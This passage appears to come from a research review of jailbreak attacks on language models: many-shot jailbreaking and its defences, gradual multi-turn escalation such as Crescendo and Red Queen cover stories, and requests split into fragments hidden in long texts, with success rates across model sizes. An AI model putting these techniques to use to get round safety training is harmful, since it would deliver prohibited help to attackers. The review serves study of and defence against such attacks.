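A later experiment changed the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 dialogues, some ordinary and some containing an attack followed by a proper reply. After 48 examples of insults, the original model gave an acceptable reply 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. On three of four test sets, the fine-tuned model's loss no longer fell as the number of examples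 grew. It also did as well as the original model on a harmless task that it could learn only from examples, so the defence had not disabled in-context learning altogether.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their training data, which included attacks in unfamiliar formats. The length of the test attacks may matter too. In the 2024 experiment, they had up to three times as many examples as the training attacks, while in the 2025 experiment none was longer than the longest training attacks. On the fourth test set the loss kept falling, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because, by their account, the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens,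 so an attack of that length would fit.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried removing the special markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next whenever they appear in a user's text. This alone stopped the attack on all three sets of harmful requests, though not on the insult test. They suspect that it worked partly because a small model cannot understand dialogue in an unfamiliar format. If so, the protection depends on a low u (the chance that the model understands the attack) and would weaken in a more capable model. This fits with Anil and colleagues' finding that Claude 2.0 was, if anything, more vulnerable when they changed the format.

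### Warnings and refusals inside the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt before the model answers. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after the user's text, telling the model that the question might be a trick. For attacks with 205 examples, this lowered the success rate against Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered it only to 54%. These results cover one model and attacks that had not been adapted to get around the warning. The researchers also did not measure whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

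Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose a defence based on a theory of why the attack works. They recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as each model read the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. After one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests. With more examples, the activations moved steadily towards those for harmless requests, and after 16 examples they were entirely on the harmless side.

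According to the theory, putting harmful examples in a prompt has much the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them, except that the effect lasts only while the model is using that prompt. The derivation is approximate and assumes small changes. It also averages over the examples instead of adding up their effects, so it explains the direction of the drift better than why the drift grows with more examples.

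If harmful examples act like training steps, then an example of a refusal should act like a step back. Chen and colleagues therefore added one fixed refusal after the user's request. Attack success fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, with little loss on ordinary tasks. It stayed about that low as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. (The paper is inconsistent about the undefended rates: it gives them for 32 examples in one place, and for 64 and 256 in another.)

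The position of the refusal mattered a great deal, which the theory does not obviously predict. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same refusal lowered the success rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. This fits the results on Claude 2.0, where refusals at the start did little and the successful warning also appeared at the end. Perhaps the models give more weight to text near the end of the prompt.

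### Examples or sheer length

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer, and the length alone could weaken a model's refusals. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with either 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 harmful requests. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length, not the number of examples. As prompts grew longer, success typically peaked early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

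The content of the examples mattered surprisingly little. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text worked. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learns harmful behaviour from harmful examples.

However, most of these prompts also contained an instruction to misbehave, which probably caused some of the misbehavior. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Harmless examples may also teach a model not to refuse, because they show an assistant answering hundreds of questions in a row. But filler text cannot teach this, so length must have some effect of its own.

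Safety training may explain why the harmful examples had so little effect. Before its instruction and safety training, Llama 3.1 8B behaved as the in-context learning account predicts: harmful examples made the attack more successful, while the model resisted harmless ones well. After that training, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which may have reduced the effect of the harmful examples but not the effect of length.

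*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that longer prompts weaken refusals even without harmful examples. Its attack, which surrounded a harmful goal with harmless text, succeeded 54.5% of the time on a Mistral model, compared with 12.5% for many-shot jailbreaking. Across the models tested, refusals weakened faster than general ability as the text grew longer. But the Mistral model also became worse at carrying out the harmful task. Both r and u in the formula u × (1 − r) fell, so a longer prompt did not always help the attacker.

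If the attack works through learning from examples, models that learn faster should be more vulnerable, but if it works because safety training has less effect in long texts, models that handle long texts better might be less vulnerable. Kim and colleagues found the larger Llama models more vulnerable to meaningless filler, which gives little support to the second, more hopeful prediction.

### Does the size effect hold for newer models?

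None of these later studies repeated the original test by measuring the exponent across different sizes of a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest is *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which gave up to 12 harmful examples to models that accept both images and text. The table shows the success rates of its text attack on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of success were with 12 examples than with none. Comparing odds is fairer here because a success rate that starts at 37% has less room to rise than one that starts at 21%.

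| Model | No examples | 12 examples | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.0% | 71.6% | 4.3 times |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 29.6% | 63.1% | 4.1 times |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.5% | 61.7% | 5.9 times |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 20.8% | 60.3% | 5.8 times |

The two larger models seem to have learned somewhat faster from the examples, as the Claude 2.0 result would suggest. The odds of a successful attack also rose more on the 30B model than on the 2B model when the attack used images, with or without text. But attacks on the larger models started from a lower success rate, and after 12 examples they still succeeded less often than attacks on the smaller ones.

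Twelve examples are too few to show whether it eventually would. The test also differs from the original attack because Zhang and colleagues altered the examples to make them more effective. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't simply a larger version of the 8B model.

Comparisons between companies' products also suggest that stronger models are not always easier to attack this way. In Chen and colleagues' tests without the added refusal, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, far less often than against the small Llama and Qwen models. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of capability, but the results show that a strong model with a long context window can resist the attack fairly well.

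Whether this lasts may depend on how much safety training larger models need. Arora and colleagues trained very small models, with at most 114 million parameters, on artificial data containing five patterns, then fine-tuned them to favour one. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to stop the other patterns from returning when the prompt contained examples of them. If this also holds for full-sized models, a developer who gives models of every size the same amount of safety training will leave the larger ones easier to attack.

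The attack can also work when the examples are spread over the turns of a conversation. When Zhang and colleagues did this with eight text examples on Qwen3-VL 8B, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% when they put eight in a single prompt.

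## Gradual escalation across a conversation

An escalation attack uses the conversation to build up the context that many-shot jailbreaking puts into one long prompt. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft described the best-known version, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), and many later studies use Crescendo as a standard test. The attack relies on the model's ability to follow a conversation, so models that do this better might be easier to manipulate.

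### Why a conversation can succeed where a single request fails

Suppose a bookshop tells its chatbot not to give away the ending of a mystery novel. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is. But a customer who chats with it about the characters and their motives may learn enough to work out the answer without ever asking for it.

Safety training works best when a user openly states a harmful purpose in a single message. In an escalating conversation, each message can look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing to block. The model can recognise the purpose only by considering the whole conversation.

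The model's own answers also become part of the text it continues. After several helpful answers on a topic, another helpful answer is a more likely continuation than a sudden refusal. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model wrote the examples itself.

The attacker can also read each answer before writing the next message. After a refusal, the attacker can reword the request, approach the subject differently or start a new conversation.

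### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model might give in because it doesn't detect where the conversation is heading, or it might detect this and answer anyway. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) investigated which happens by examining the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on each model, along with harmless conversations on matching topics. They then subtracted the average activations for the harmless conversations from the average for the harmful ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and a new conversation scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

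These scores separated harmful conversations from harmless ones only weakly in the early turns, but much better in the middle and late turns, especially for Crescendo. The separation was usually best when the model was given the whole conversation. It got worse when Husieva and Alvarez gave the model only the latest message or merged all the messages into one, so the models were using information from earlier turns.

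Husieva and Alvarez also computed the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, as a stand-in for refusal, and found that it had little in common with the direction for harmfulness. The models seem to have detected the harm without refusing, so the attacks apparently did not work by hiding it. Yu and colleagues similarly found that a model can apparently detect planted instructions and still follow them. If this holds more widely, a stronger model may detect dangerous conversations more reliably and still be no safer, unless its training links detection to refusal.

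These results are correlations, and Husieva and Alvarez did not change the activations to see whether the models' behaviour changed. They point out that later messages in an attack tend to state the harmful aim more openly, which could by itself make the conversations easier to tell apart. The three models are also about the same size, so the experiment does not test the effect of scale.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues reported a different result in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an earlier paper that Husieva and Alvarez discuss. In five hand-written Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B, the model's activations for its own final answer moved towards those for harmless text as the turns accumulated. The two findings are compatible because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations on the model's answer, while Husieva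 and Alvarez measured them at the end of the user's message. A model could represent the request as harmful and its own reply as harmless.

### Turns, wording and extra attempts

Besides having more turns, a multi-turn attack usually differs from a single request in its wording and in how many chances the attacker gets. To isolate the effect of turns, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, 2024) wrote prompts that they could send whole or split across several turns. The prompts used a simple code in which harmless words stood for harmful ones. The researchers tested 382 prompts on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the answers by hand.

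The prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time when given in one turn and 24.1% when split across several. Among cases where the model understood the request, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%. The wider gap suggests that splitting a prompt made it slightly harder for the model to understand but less likely to be refused.

The difference is small on average but varies widely between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. On GPT-3.5, which often failed to understand either version, a third of the successful attacks worked only in a single turn and none worked only over several. These results are consistent with the idea that splitting a request helps the attacker only when the model is fairly capable. However, Gibbs and colleagues tested fewer than 50 prompts per model on average, and their conversations did not escalate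 or adapt to the model's answers.

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that hides the user's purpose behind a cover story, varying both the wording and the number of turns. On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 0.64% of the time, and adding empty turns raised that only to 0.9%. With the cover story in a single message, the rate was 64.73%, and with the story spread over three turns it was 87.62%. Most of the increase therefore came from concealment, and spreading the story over three turns added 23 percentage points. The three-turn version also included the assistant's side of the conversation, so those replies may account for some of the 23 points.

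Extra attempts can have a larger effect than that. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated scripted conversations up to ten times without changing a word, so only the randomness in the model's answers varied. A sample of the Red Queen conversations succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 38.3% of the time on the first try and 89.0% of the time within ten tries, according to one of their judges.

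MultiBreak is a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations with two to six turns. Song and colleagues built it by repeatedly training models to write attacks and keeping the attacks that worked. They report that these conversations succeed more often than single prompts, and that the advantage grows with the number of turns. But a different program wrote the single prompts, so the wording differed as well as the number of turns. In a smaller test with 50 new requests, longer conversations did not always succeed more often. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain requests succeeded 8.0% of the time, conversations of two to six turns 20.8%, and conversations of seven to ten turns 14.8%. On the other two models, the longest conversations succeeded most often, but only by one or two percentage points.

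MultiBreak also shows that the choice of judge can reverse a comparison between a weak model and a strong one. Song and colleagues judged whether attacks succeeded using Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text, and a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. According to Llama Guard, the attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time against a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and 74.8% against GPT-4.1-mini. According to the OpenAI judge, the rates were 26.6% and 80.4%. On a sample labelled by people, the OpenAI judge matched the human labels for 91.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers but only 13.4% of the DeepSeek model's. Llama Guard matched them for 77.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers, but it flagged 60% of that model's harmless answers as unsafe.

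In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how an attack's budget and the choice of judge affect its success rate. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. In one setting, each attack kept its original rules, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the other, each attack was limited to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o.

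| Attack | Own rules, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Own rules, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

Chain of Attack looks strongest under its own rules but ranks third when all the attacks have the same budget and judges. Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success comes mostly from a lenient judge, and ActorBreaker loses more than half of its success when it cannot restart. Crescendo hardly depends on a large budget.

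Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful attacks under equal conditions, are the only two that write each message after seeing the model's previous answer. The other three plan the conversation in advance and change it only when something goes wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with those of the other attacks, its success rate fell substantially. Changing how it reworded or retried failed messages made less difference. The researchers suggest that the two leading attacks may make better use of the model's answers.

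### Larger models in the Red Queen tests

Jiang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. They tested ten models, in five pairs of one smaller and one larger model, on 56,000 prompts and conversations that combined 40 versions of the cover story with 1,400 harmful actions. The table compares the success rate when the story is in a single message with the average rate when it runs over three to five turns.

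| Model | One message | Three to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 21.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 29.6% | 49.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 10.5% | 31.1% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 36.6% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.4% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 82.1% |

Over several turns, the larger model had the higher average in every pair. It was also more vulnerable in 14 of the 15 separate comparisons at three, four and five turns. The exception was Mixtral at three turns, where the larger model's rate was 28.0% and the smaller model's was 29.6%.

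In a single message, the smaller model in both Llama pairs gave in to the cover story more often than the larger one. Spreading the story over three turns lowered Llama 3 8B's rate from 36.8% to 13.4% and raised Llama 3 70B's from 20.4% to 52.4%. The user's text was the same in both versions, so something about the conversation format affected the two models in opposite ways. This supports the causal version of the claim better than the overall trend does, because a general difference in safety training should affect both formats.

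Jiang and colleagues suggest that the trend arises because larger models understand the scenario and accept it, while smaller ones lose track of it or cannot write a useful plan. When they read the answers, they found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B sometimes misunderstood the scenario and produced meaningless plans. But they did not measure understanding separately from attack success, so they could not test whether it explains the difference between the models. The failed attacks are also hard to classify, because the models seldom refused outright and tended to write a harmless plan that fitted the scenario. A model that did this may have missed the harmful request (a low u in the formula u × (1 − r)) or politely avoided it (a high r).

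The test had 56,000 prompts but only ten versions of the cover story for each conversation length, all written by Llama 3.1 70B. The conversations followed a script, so the results do not show how the models would respond to an attacker who adapts.

### Small models that lose the thread

A study of much smaller models comes closer to testing the explanation. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They put 70 harmful questions to each model in twelve ways: as a plain request, through ten single-prompt attacks and through Crescendo. They then compared model size with attack success rate using rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 would mean that the success rate always rises with model size, and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

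The correlation between model size and the average success rate was +0.11, which was not statistically significant. For two of the single-prompt attacks, which read mostly as ordinary language, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, both significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at understanding these prompts and therefore more likely to act on them.

Attack success was more clearly related to general ability than to model size. Wang and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.71 for plain requests but +0.54 for Crescendo. The more capable small models tended to be better at refusing plain requests but worse at resisting an escalating conversation. Averaging over many kinds of attack can hide these opposite trends.

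Two MobiLlama models show why the weakest models can look safe. They complied with 52.9% and 64.3% of the plain requests, so they clearly did not have strong safety training, but Crescendo succeeded against them only 1.4% and 8.6% of the time. To check whether the models had lost track of the conversation, Wang and colleagues used another model to score how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal. The families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, and also had the largest drop in relevance from plain requests to attacks. This is more direct evidence about u than Jiang and colleagues had, although some of the irrelevant answers could be refusals.

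The Qwen3 models follow the same pattern within one family. The table includes a 14-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Model | Plain request | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% | 45.7% |

With only 70 questions, the differences between models adjacent in size could be due to chance, and for Crescendo the difference between the smallest and largest models is only borderline significant. The trend also may not continue among large models, since nearly all of them can follow a conversation.

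Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini that have the same number of parameters but different context windows. Crescendo succeeded 37.1% of the time against the version with a window of about 4,000 tokens and 48.6% against the one with 128,000. The researchers suggest that the shorter window may cut off or lose parts of a long attack. The difference is only eight questions, and Microsoft may have trained the two versions differently in other ways.

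### Success rates near 100%

The main evidence against a size trend comes from much larger models. In December 2025, *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models from eight companies on the same 100 harmful requests, for a total of 1,000 runs. TEMPEST is an automated attack that runs several conversations, or branches, with the target side by side and drops the least promising ones. Young allowed up to six branches of up to five turns each, and stopped each run as soon as one branch succeeded.

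| Model | Parameters | Success rate | Average turns | Messages to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 1.1 | 306 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 78% | 9.8 | 8,038 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 73% | 11.4 | 7,974 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 22.7 | 4,260 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% | 2.0 | 2,409 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% | 3.6 | 3,318 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% | 1.6 | 715 |
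| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 1.0 | 115 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 1.6 | 1,269 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 17.2 | 2,804 |

Attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against six models, ranging from the smallest in the test to one of the two largest. Young reports a rank correlation of −0.12 between model size and attack success, far from significant (p = 0.74), and concludes that size does not predict how well a model resists. The correlation depends heavily on Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers. Without that model, the rates in the table give a correlation of about +0.2, which is also not significant with only nine models.

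An attack success rate near 100% shows that a model has almost no lasting resistance to this attack with this budget, so its developer cannot count on refusals to stop a persistent attacker. Mistral Large 3 complied with every request, which shows that size alone does not protect a model.

But success rates this close to 100% don't show that the models are equally vulnerable. If a model gives in to all 100 requests, the attack's true success rate could still be as low as about 97%, so the differences among the six models could easily be chance. Repeated attempts also push the rates towards 100%, even for models that differ considerably in vulnerability. The number of messages better indicates how hard the attacker had to work. Among these six models, it ranged from 115 for Mistral Large 3 to 3,318 for Cogito 2.1, with no obvious relation to size.

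A size trend would also be hard to detect because six of the ten models are at the ceiling. The correlation depends mostly on the other four, which come from three companies and differ in far more than size. The gpt-oss models are the only two from the same family that differ in size. The larger one gave in slightly less often (73% against 78%), but this difference could also easily be due to chance.

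The test also provides little evidence about gradual escalation. Five of the six most vulnerable models gave in within two turns on average, so for those models Young mainly measured how well the opening messages worked.

The rates may also be somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was itself one of the targets. Young had Llama Guard check a sample of 500 conversations, and the two judges agreed on 78.8% of them. Of the 106 they disagreed on, DeepSeek alone judged 74 harmful and Llama Guard alone judged 32 harmful.

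### Smaller and larger models from the same family

Zhang and colleagues' tests of 21 targets avoid most of the ceiling problem and include eight pairs of models from the same family. They used the same limits and judge for every target. Besides Crescendo and X-Teaming, they ran a combined attack that writes messages as Crescendo does and follows X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying. Each cell gives the figure for the smaller or cheaper model first, then the figure for the larger or more expensive one.

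| Pair | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 8B, 70B | 57.9%, 68.6% | 47.8%, 74.2% | 71.1%, 88.7% |
| Llama 4: Scout, Maverick | 64.8%, 63.5% | 59.8%, 56.0% | 89.9%, 77.4% |
| Qwen 3: 4B, 30B | 62.9%, 74.2% | 67.7%, 62.4% | 83.7%, 88.7% |
| Qwen 3.5: Flash, Plus | 28.3%, 36.5% | 23.3%, 39.6% | 65.4%, 52.2% |
| Gemma 4: E4B, 26B | 48.4%, 58.5% | 46.5%, 47.8% | 78.6%, 73.4% |
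| Gemini 3: Flash, Pro | 73.0%, 62.9% | 53.5%, 40.3% | 86.2%, 63.5% |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet | 21.4%, 30.8% | 0.6%, 3.1% | 18.2%, 24.5% |
| Nemotron 3: Nano, Super | 65.4%, 42.1% | 57.9%, 37.7% | 88.7%, 56.0% |

Results rise from the smaller model to the larger in 12 of the 24 comparisons and fall in the other 12. Llama 3 fits the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, with a clear rise under all three attacks, while Gemini 3 and Nemotron 3 show equally clear falls. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 rise under Crescendo and X-Teaming but fall under the combined attack. The Claude comparison does not isolate size, because Sonnet ran with reasoning on and Haiku ran with it off.

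Success rates differed more between companies than within the model pairs. Under the combined attack, they ranged from 18.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.4% on Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, a difference of 81 percentage points. The largest difference within a pair was 33 points, between the two Nemotron models. The commercial products may also have filters outside the model.

A newer and more capable model can also be much harder to manipulate. Crescendo's success rate fell from 78.6% on GPT-4o to 25.2% on GPT-5, and the combined attack's fell from 84.3% to 38.7%. Song and colleagues found a similar difference using conversations written by people, which succeeded on the first try 40.2% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 8.7% against GPT-5 when judged by Llama Guard, or 70.1% and 42.2% when judged by their other judge. These results are evidence against the claim that newer, more capable products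 are easier to manipulate, at least for OpenAI's models. They don't show whether greater capability itself makes a model easier to manipulate, because the comparisons combine its effects with those of new safety training, reasoning and filters.

### Training models on the attacks

Jiang and colleagues showed that targeted training can remove the tendency for larger models to be more vulnerable. They trained three Llama 3.1 models on about 11,200 pairs of answers to Red Queen conversations, teaching them to prefer a safe answer to a harmful one. Before training, the attack success rate rose from 19.8% at 8 billion parameters to 37.9% at 70 billion and 50.2% at 405 billion. After training, the rates were 1.2%, 1.3% and 0.1%. The models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The largest model went from most to least vulnerable, so its greater ability to follow a conversation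 did not prevent it from learning to refuse.

The test conversations used the same cover stories as the training data, with different harmful actions, so the result does not show that the models would resist an unfamiliar kind of conversation. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training against one kind of attack may not protect models against others. They trained three small models against one of the single-prompt attacks, and the average success rate over all twelve methods fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training stopped working, and several similar ones almost did, but Crescendo succeeded nearly as often as before.

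## Reassembling a request scattered through a long text

In a reassembly attack, the attacker scatters the harmful purpose through one long text, rather than over several messages as in an escalation attack, and asks the model what the pieces mean together. People often ask language models this kind of question about long documents for ordinary reasons.

### Finding, combining and judging

Suppose a company's assistant can read the office messages, and its developer has told it not to spoil surprises. In four separate messages, people mention that Maria's birthday is on Friday, ask others to park behind the building that day, confirm a cake order, and ask someone to keep Maria in a meeting until five. No message contains the word "party". Maria then asks the assistant what is happening on Friday.

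The model has to find the four messages among hundreds of others, infer from them that Maria's colleagues are planning a surprise party for her, and decide not to tell her. A model that fails to find or combine the messages keeps the secret by accident, while one that does both without considering whether it should tell Maria will clearly describe the plan to her.

In the formula u × (1 − r), u covers finding and combining the pieces, and r covers judging the request. Longer context windows and better reasoning should raise u. They might also raise r if the model recognizes the attack. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, warned that "the same improved capabilities amplify the dual-use risks", but experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

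### Fifteen models and a hundred requests

The main experiment comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and used one of Google's Gemini models to break each request up in three ways:

- two fragments that only have to be read together;
- three fragments that form a chain, each referring to the one before;
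- four fragments with no stated links, so that the model must infer a missing idea before it can connect them. (In Maria's case, the missing idea is that she isn't supposed to know.)

As a control, they also put the original request into the text word for word. The surrounding text came from old books and was either 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long. A third version had no surrounding text. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which did not mention the harmful goal. They ran the resulting 1,200 prompts on 15 models.

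Another model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an answer that fully does what the harmful request asked). Only a 5 counted as unsafe. The results are given as a safety ratio:

safety ratio = answers scored below 5 / all answers.

This is 100% minus the attack success rate. The standard for a successful attack is strict, so an answer with clearly prohibited content that misses part of the request scores 4 and counts as safe. Three judges gave the same score about 96% of the time, so the choice of judge made little difference.

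The table shows the safety ratio averaged over all 15 models.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three linked fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four unlinked fragments | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the drop in the safety ratio came from splitting the request. Even with no added text, when the models had only a few sentences to read, the ratio fell by 40 to 48 percentage points. Adding 16,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 11 to 14 points, and increasing the text to 64,000 tokens lowered it very little further. At 64,000 tokens, the gap between stated and split requests was 52.6 points (95% confidence interval 49.2 to 56.1).

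The three kinds of split differ in the number of fragments as well as in the links between them, so the small differences between the last three rows don't show that harder reasoning makes models less safe. Some fragments also hinted at the harmful request on their own. When Fu and colleagues had a separate model check the fragments, it found none that contained a complete request, but 53.7% of the sets had at least one that hinted at something harmful, which the tested models could have noticed before combining anything.

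### Understanding the goal and answering anyway

An answer that scores 5 has to meet the harmful request, so the model that wrote it must have put the fragments together. Answers that counted as safe are harder to interpret, because the model may have refused or may have failed to reassemble the request.

Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless goals from the same subject areas, split and hidden in the same way. The three models they tested (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash) reconstructed 95% to 100% of these goals at every length. All the reported figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 goals per condition, but rates this high are still strong evidence that the models could do the task.

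These figures give a rough estimate of u, so we can use the formula to estimate r, which covers every answer short of full compliance, not just outright refusals. On the hardest split, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 14% of the time with no added text and 60% of the time at 64,000 tokens. If u was close to 1 in both cases, r fell from about 0.86 to 0.40. The longer text apparently halved the model's resistance to the harmful goal without reducing its ability to combine the fragments. This estimate assumes that harmful and harmless goals are about equally hard to reconstruct, but a model might handle them differently, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

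On gpt-oss-120b, the safety ratio was about the same whether the fragments were near the beginning, middle or end of the text. Models often have trouble finding information in the middle of a long text, and if this had been protecting gpt-oss-120b, the model should have looked safer when the fragments were there.

The distance between fragments did matter for that model. Averaged over texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, its safety ratio was 86.1% when the fragments were side by side and 68.0% when they were spread out. It could reconstruct scattered harmless goals almost perfectly, so the distance seems to have made the harm harder to recognize without making the content harder to use. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored between 72% and 74% in both arrangements.

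A high safety ratio can overstate how safe a weaker model is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests in several languages. The models identified 99.2% of the harmful goals in English but at most 48.4% in any of four languages with less training data. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, so the models looked safer in languages they understood badly. An audit of 200 of their "non-harmful" answers in Chinese and Hindi found that only 40.0% were real refusals. In most of the others, the model avoided the question because of the language or failed to write a usable answer. Among larger models, most non-harmful answers were real refusals.

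### Recognition without refusal

A model may assemble a harmful goal from scattered pieces and still help with it because detecting harm doesn't always lead it to refuse. Husieva and Alvarez found signs of this in escalating conversations, and three studies of models' internal activations also suggest it. These studies all used ordinary requests instead of scattered ones, so they suggest a mechanism for reassembly attacks but don't test it.

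*HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found the same structure in five model families. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect harmful intent from a model's activations. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous partway through the model's layers but still got a harmful answer. Skipping one later layer could also turn a refusal into a harmful answer, which suggests that the model needs further processing to refuse after it detects harm.

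*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Editing the model's internal representation of a request changed whether the model judged the request harmful much more than whether it refused. Refusal seemed to depend on how harmful the request looked on the surface. When the harm lay in the user's intent, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests. A request scattered through a long text is an extreme case, because no single sentence states what the user wants.

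### The effect of length

Kim and colleagues had shown in tests of many-shot jailbreaking that meaningless filler can weaken refusals. *LongGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in safety classifiers, separate models that check text for unsafe content. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average.

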